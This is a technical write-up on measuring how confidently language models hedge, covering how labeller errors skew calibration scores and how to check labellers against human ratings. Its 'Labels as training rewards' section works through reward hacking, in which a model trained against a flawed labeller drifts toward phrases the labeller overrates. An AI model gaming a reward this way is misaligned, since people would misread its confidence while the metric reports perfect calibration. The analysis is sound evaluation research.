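People disagree with each other, so no labeller can agree perfectly with all of them, and a labeller's score means little without a human comparison. On neutral statements, seven of the ten models that Belem and colleagues tested agreed with the population better than individual people did. Gemini Pro's error was 4.09 points, compared with 8.91 for the average person.

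Part of this advantage comes from averaging. Each person rated a phrase twice, whereas each model rated it in 60 statements, so averaging removes much more of the random variation from the models' ratings. The models also give very uniform answers. The middle half of the human answers for a phrase covered 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.15 for GPT-4. Sampling at a higher temperature left GPT-4's figure unchanged but raised GPT-4o's from 3.85 to 39.15. Running a labeller several times is therefore an unreliable way to estimate how much human readers disagree.

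For the 800 longer texts, the correlation between one coder's ratings and the average was about 0.7, so Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.680, did about as well as a typical coder. But a labeller can do better than a typical coder, because it only has to predict the average. If the ratings of any two people correlate at $\rho$ and $k$ people rate each text, a perfect labeller's correlation with the average rating would be

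$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

assuming that the raters' individual deviations are independent. With $\rho = 0.5$ and five raters, the ceiling is 0.91. With two raters it is 0.82. A correlation of 0.68 would leave room for improvement in either case.

### Claims, newer models and other languages

Most of these checks concern phrases, short answers or whole texts, so they don't test whether a labeller gives the right number to each claim in a paragraph with several hedges. Band and colleagues come closest by comparing Claude with crowdworkers, but their comparison covers answers to questions about a paragraph, not the labels Claude gave to single claims in the biographies.

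The same papers give much higher validation figures for a different task, and the two sets of figures are easy to confuse. Yona and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 with human judgement for intrinsic confidence, which depends on whether sampled answers contradict each other. In a similar check on 300 examples, Liu and Cohan found that Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the annotators 98% of the time. Unlike the question of whether "1961" contradicts "1962", the question of what probability "I think" conveys has no right answer. Liu and Cohan consider a check of decisiveness by a few authors unreliable for this reason, and use ratings from larger groups.

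The evidence on belief bias comes from models that Belem and colleagues tested between April and June 2024. Liu and Cohan's comparison includes newer models, but not paired true and false statements. Newer models encode more facts, which creates more opportunities for bias, but they may also be better at keeping those facts separate from the speaker's view. The 2024 results can't show which effect is stronger.

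All these human ratings are also for English text. Belem and colleagues recruited only people in the United States whose first language was English, and they warn that "probable" and "very likely" may differ significantly in meaning between English and Chinese. They mention earlier work in which GPT-4's readings in Chinese differed from those of Americans, but this could reflect cultural differences rather than an error by the model. A labeller for Chinese text needs ratings from Chinese readers.

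### A procedure for checking a labeller

A research team can check a labeller on its own texts with a few thousand human ratings. The sample should contain enough of each kind of claim to reveal errors that an overall average would hide:

| Kind of claim | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | "The bridge opened in 1937." | Labels below 1.0 |
| Common hedge | "It probably took four years." | A constant shift |
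| Unlisted or combined hedges | "I'm fairly sure, though I could be wrong." | Poor generalisation |
| Doubt or denial | "It is unlikely that it opened in 1927." | A reversed score |
| Stated number | "There is a 10% chance that I'm wrong." | A miscopied or reversed number |
| Several claims in one sentence | "It opened in 1937 and possibly cost $35 million." | A hedge on the wrong claim |

The check could then proceed as follows:

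1. **Draw about 100 claims of each kind.** If the differences between labels and average human ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 claims will give the mean difference to within about 3 points. With 25 claims, the margin would be 6 points.
2. **Have at least five people rate each claim.** They should see the same text and answer the same question as the labeller. For six kinds of claim, this requires 3,000 ratings. The raters should come from the intended readership, and the researchers should keep every individual rating, not just the averages.
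3. **Choose the prompt on one half of the claims and test it on the other.** Otherwise the reported result will favour the prompt that happened to suit the sample. If the margins from step 1 have to hold for the test half, the sample must be twice as large.
4. **Report the mean difference and the mean absolute error for each kind of claim.** The mean difference shows a constant shift, and the mean absolute error also includes scatter. An overall figure should weight each kind by its frequency in the texts under study, where flat statements may dominate. Correlation is a useful addition if the researchers calculate it for hedged claims alone.
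5. **Compare the labeller with individual raters.** For each claim, leave out one person, average the other ratings, and measure how far that person and the labeller are from the average. This gives both of them the same target.
6. **Allow for noise in the human averages.** If ratings of the same claim have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of five has an error variance of 400/5 = 80 squared points. A measured squared error of 225 would then correspond to about 145 for the labeller itself, or a typical error of 12 points instead of 15.

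The researchers can test for belief bias without human ratings by writing 100 pairs of statements that differ in one fact, such as "It is possible that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" and the same sentence with 1927. Human ratings aren't needed because both statements in a pair should get the same label. The researchers should also ask the labeller separately whether each statement is true and leave out pairs it gets wrong, since a fact it hasn't learned can't bias its labels.

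For each hedge, researchers subtract the label for the false statement from the label for the true one in each pair, then average the differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 pairs will give the average to within about 3 points. The test should include "possible" as well as stronger hedges, and the results for each hedge should stay separate, because the average gap across hedges could be small even if the gap for one hedge is large. Researchers can easily repeat the test whenever they change the prompt or the provider replaces the model.

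## How label errors change calibration results

Suppose a text contains 100 claims. Forty are flat statements, of which 34 are true. Another 40 begin with "I believe", and 24 of those are true. The last 20 state a confidence of 75%, and 15 of those are true. The flat statements get a confidence label of 1.0 and the claims with stated numbers get 0.75, so only the label for "I believe" is open to dispute.

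| Wording | Claims | Accuracy | Label | Share of the ECE if "I believe" is 0.60 | Share of the ECE if "I believe" is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 40 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "I believe" | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 or 0.80 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "75%" | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 0.73 | | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The ECE (the weighted average gap between label and accuracy) more than doubles, although no word of the text has changed. For any label $x$ given to "I believe", it is

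$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.06 + 0.4\,|x - 0.6|$$

The factor of 0.4 is the share of claims that use the phrase. If each phrase has its own group, an error in its label can change the ECE by at most the error times that share. A bad label for a rare hedge therefore has little effect on the ECE, while even a small error in the label for flat statements can have a large one.

With ordinary bins, a small change in the value assigned to a hedge can change the ECE sharply. Suppose all 20 of the claims with a stated 75% had been true. If "I believe" is assigned 0.80, it shares a bin with those claims. Their underconfidence offsets more than half of the overconfidence of "I believe", and the ECE is 0.09. If "I believe" is assigned 0.81, it moves into the next bin and the ECE rises to 0.19.

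### Scatter and bias towards the truth

Labels for a phrase can be right on average and still raise the ECE. If the labeller gives 0.4 to a random half of the "I believe" claims and 0.8 to the other half, the average is 0.60. But about 60% of the claims in each half are true, so each label is off by about 0.2, and the ECE is again about 0.14. Averaging the labels for each phrase before calculating the ECE removes this error.

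AUROC measures how well the labels separate true claims from false ones. It depends only on the order of the labels (ties count half), so different mistakes affect it. In the example, AUROC is 0.65 whenever "I believe" is labeled below 0.75. Labeling it 0.80 ranks it above the stated 75% and lowers AUROC to 0.59.

A labeller that assigns higher confidence to true claims than to false ones with the same wording distorts both AUROC and ECE. Suppose it gives "I believe" 0.63 when the claim is true and 0.56 when it is false, a gap of 7 points, like the average that Belem and colleagues found for the better models. The AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, even though the hedge is identical in the true and false claims. The ECE also rises, from 0.06 to 0.24, because a bin edge happens to lie between the two labels.

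### The biography results

Band and colleagues did not train their models to write biographies, so the biography test shows whether the hedging carries over to a new task. They assigned a confidence of 1.0 to every claim from models that don't express confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) for those models equals the share of their claims that are false.

Comparing that figure with the reported ECE shows how much of each result comes from the labels:

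| Writing model | Accuracy | ECE if every label were 1.0 | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 36.3% | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained for factuality | 39.9% | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on hedged summaries | 44.5% | 0.555 | 0.301 |
| The same model after reward training | 46.8% | 0.532 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 71.8% | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, asked to state its uncertainty | 76.0% | 0.241 | 0.210 |

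The labels halve the ECE of the reward-trained model but lower GPT-4's much less. Asking GPT-4 to state its uncertainty lowered its ECE by 0.072, of which 0.041 came from higher accuracy and 0.031 from the labels.

No reasonable phrase list could reverse the ranking of the hedging and non-hedging Llama models. Even a reader who ignored every hedge would score the reward-trained model at 0.532, which is better than the 0.601 of the model trained for factuality.

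The reward-trained model's ECE is only 0.016 lower than that of GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.253 to 0.280 and 0.272 to 0.291). If a fifth of the reward-trained model's claims contain "I believe" and the model is overconfident on them, raising the phrase's label from 0.65 to 0.75 would add 0.02 to its ECE and put GPT-4 ahead. Wallsten's list omits the phrase, and both labels are defensible readings of it.

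The 0.035 improvement from reward training is harder to judge. A new phrase list would change the results of both versions, probably in the same direction because they use similar phrases. But reward training may have changed how often the model uses each phrase, so a new list could still change the size of the improvement.

A labeller that assigned a confidence of 0.73 to every claim in these biographies would get the same ECE of 0.266, so this figure also doesn't show that the hedges separate correct claims from incorrect ones. Band and colleagues therefore also plot accuracy at each level of confidence and describe the calibration in those plots as non-trivial.

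### The faithfulness score and its baseline

Labels matter just as much when researchers compare them with the writing model's intrinsic confidence instead of the truth. For a response $R$ to a question $Q$ that contains the claims $A_1$ to $A_n$, Yona and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}_M(R; Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i; R, Q) - \mathrm{conf}_M(A_i)\bigr|$$

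where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the confidence label and $\mathrm{conf}_M$ the intrinsic confidence. A response with a single claim, labelled 0.75 and with an intrinsic confidence of 0.4, scores 0.65.

Averaging this score over many responses gives a misleading result for a model that never hedges. All its labels are 1.0, so its average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence. If its average intrinsic confidence is 0.8, it scores 0.8 despite never expressing doubt.

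Yona and colleagues therefore group the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and weight the bins equally. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that always answers decisively now scores about 0.5, because intrinsic confidence averages 0.5 across equally weighted bins from 0 to 1.

With an ordinary prompt, the five models scored 0.52 to 0.57 on two question datasets. With prompts that asked for hedging, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 and GPT-4 reached 0.63, both on PopQA. Every other combination of model, hedging prompt and dataset scored 0.59 or less.

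The baseline of 0.5 depends on the labeller giving flat statements exactly 1.0. If it gives every answer the same label $d$, the score is

$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

where $v$ is the intrinsic confidence. This gives 0.59 for a label of 0.9 and 0.66 for a label of 0.8. A labeller that scored flat statements slightly too low would thus lift a model that never hedges to the level of nearly all the hedging results. The formula peaks at 0.75 for $d = 0.5$, so a model that called every answer fifty-fifty would beat even Gemini Ultra.

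Yona and colleagues say that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. This is true if each answer is randomly assigned either full decisiveness or none, but if the level is drawn uniformly from the whole scale, the score is about 0.67. Anyone using cMFG should therefore measure the baseline by running the labeller on unhedged answers, and also report the score for the best constant label.

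Labels biased towards the truth, meaning too high for true claims and too low for false ones, can also inflate faithfulness. A model usually repeats its true answers more consistently than its false ones, so these labels tend to correlate with its intrinsic confidence even if its hedges don't.

Liu and colleagues use the same faithfulness formula with a different labeller, whose scores agreed much better with human ratings than the original setup's did. A difference between the two papers' results for the same model could therefore come from the labeller alone.

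### Comparing models with a trained scorer

Tao and colleagues used their trained scorer to label answers to SimpleQA from a range of models. They asked each question once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to hedge when uncertain:

| Writing model | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | 0.196 | 0.616 | 0.818 |
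| GPT-5 mini | 0.484 | 0.342 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.504 | 0.528 |

The instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 4's ECE by 0.346. The scorer's typical error on its own test sentences was 0.07, so an error of that size couldn't account for the improvement. But GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 mini with the plain prompt was only 0.013, so a slight change in the label for one common wording could reverse it.

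Unhedged answers may also get lower labels here than in other studies, because the scorer's training data came from the same crowdworkers who rated one unhedged sentence 78 out of 100 on average. If the scorer labels unhedged answers 0.85, an overconfident model that never hedges will have an ECE 0.15 lower than if its answers were labeled 1.0, as is usual. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with those for Band and colleagues' unhedged models. The effect would be largest with the plain prompt, which presumably produces the most unhedged answers, so telling models to hedge may help more than the table suggests.

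The same problem affects comparisons between hedges and stated numbers. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE was 0.495 when it stated its confidence as a number, far worse than the 0.196 for its hedges. But a stated 95% is counted as 95%, while the value of a hedge depends on the scorer. On a hard set of questions, where models are mostly overconfident, a scorer that assigns too little confidence to hedges makes them look better calibrated than numbers. AUROC doesn't have this weakness, and the hedges also did better on it, at 0.818 against 0.492. Some of that difference may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues count as 0 when calculating AUROC.

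### Labels as training rewards

If a labeller assigns the wrong confidence to a phrase, the error affects an evaluation only as often as the writing model uses that phrase. When the labels serve as a reward in training, however, the model can learn to use the phrase more often because the labeller misreads it.

Suppose a writing model is right 80% of the time on some kind of question and can introduce its answer with "I believe" or "very likely". The labeller reads these phrases as 0.8 and 0.9, but people read them as 0.65 and 0.8. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the labeller takes from the text for the correct answer, and the remaining probability goes to a single rival answer. The expected rewards are

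$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8\ln 0.9 + 0.2\ln 0.1 \approx -0.54$$

Training favours "I believe", which leaves people at 0.65 when they should be at 0.8. The labeller would report perfect calibration.

Band and colleagues trained their model with a reward of this kind. As a precaution, they subtracted a penalty from the reward, with a weight of 0.1, for text that the model would have been unlikely to write before reward training. They also added a small constant, which they found reduced reward hacking (gaining reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated).

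The penalty discourages strange new wording but allows a gradual shift between familiar phrases. In the example, the rewards differ by about 0.044, so the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of "I believe" against "very likely" by $e^{0.044/0.1}$, or about 1.56. If the model had used the two phrases equally often, it would now choose "I believe" 61% of the time.

To check whether their improvement held for people, they had crowdworkers read answers to 1,008 trivia questions:

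| Llama 2 7B | ECE, Claude as reader | ECE, people as readers | Correlation between Claude's and people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.166 | 0.163 | 0.618 |
| After reward training | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.626 |

With human readers, most of the improvement remained and the correlation hardly changed. If the model had learned to exploit machine readings, the improvement should have largely disappeared and the correlation should have dropped.

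This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. Band and colleagues point out that many of the model's confidence statements are percentages, which leave little room for different interpretations. They also dropped five annotators whose agreement with Claude fell below a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, and discarded their labels, so the remaining annotators were partly selected for agreeing with Claude. Nobody repeated the human test on the biographies, which contain more worded hedges.

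The reward also covered only the answer to one question per paragraph. A wrong confidence statement about anything else in the paragraph did not directly affect the reward, which may be one reason the model still writes "I am certain" before so many vague closing claims.

Fine-tuning can carry a similar risk even without a reward. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on hedged sentences that matched its intrinsic confidence. On NQ-Open, its ECE fell from 0.440 to 0.284 and its AUROC rose from 0.501 to 0.733. On SimpleQA, its ECE fell only from 0.778 to 0.755. The same four models, given the same prompt, wrote both these training sentences and the sentences used to train the scorer. Fine-tuning therefore probably moved Qwen3-8B's style closer to the scorer's training data, so part of the gain could come from more favourable or more accurate scoring. Human ratings of its answers before and after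 fine-tuning would show whether it did.

The full method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, which includes the labelling prompt, changes text after it has been written. It estimates the confidence an answer expresses, adjusts that number to match past accuracy, finds hedges with a value close to the adjusted number in a phrase list, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. The paper reports calibration improvements of up to 58%.

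The adjustment corrects for a labeller whose readings are all too high, but only until the program has to choose a phrase. If the list assigns 0.8 to "I believe" and people read it as 0.65, the program will use "I believe" for an answer that should be stated with 0.8 confidence, and people will read it as 0.65. Labellers that also read "I believe" as 0.8 will still rate the rewritten text as well calibrated.

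Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that better labels can go along with better text for people. Their prompts, which tell a model to reflect on its own confidence, raised faithfulness scores by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those produced without the prompts in 83% of comparisons. These preferences support the direction of the improvement but can't confirm its size, because they don't show what probability the judges took from either answer.

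### Reporting a range

A phrase list describes one kind of reader, so researchers can repeat the calculation with several lists and report how the result varies. For the 100-claim text, the Illinois survey's answers for "we believe" give the following results:

| Reading | Flat statements | "I believe" | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the middle half | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
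| Median | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| High end of the middle half | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Median, with less trust in flat statements | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

A fair summary would be an ECE of 0.08 to 0.16. The upper end would rise to 0.18 if "I believe" were read as 30%, the lowest reading that Tao and colleagues call reasonable.

This takes almost no work if the labeller records the hedge for each claim along with the number, because the researchers can replace the labels in a spreadsheet without running a model again. For combined hedges that no list covers, they can use two or three labelling prompts or shift the labels by the error they found in a human check.

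Researchers comparing two writing models should calculate the difference in ECE under each list before summarising across lists. Suppose a second text has the same wording as the first, but 36 of its 40 flat statements are true instead of 34. Under the three lists that put flat statements at 1.0, its ECE ranges from 0.06 to 0.14, compared with 0.08 to 0.16 for the first text. The ranges overlap heavily, but the second text's ECE is 0.02 lower under each of the three lists.

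In other comparisons, which text is better calibrated depends on the list. A text that states all its confidence in percentages, with an ECE of 0.10, beats the original if "I believe" means less than 0.50 or more than 0.70, and loses if it means something in between. At the survey median of 0.75, the text with percentages wins. Reporting the break-even values of 0.50 and 0.70 lets readers apply their own interpretation of the phrase.

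The lists should include any values known to favour one side. For the biographies, that means labelling "I believe" at both 0.65 and 0.75, and flat statements at both 1.0 and 0.9. Band and colleagues have released their evaluation code and prompts, so another team could rerun the comparison with GPT-4 this way.
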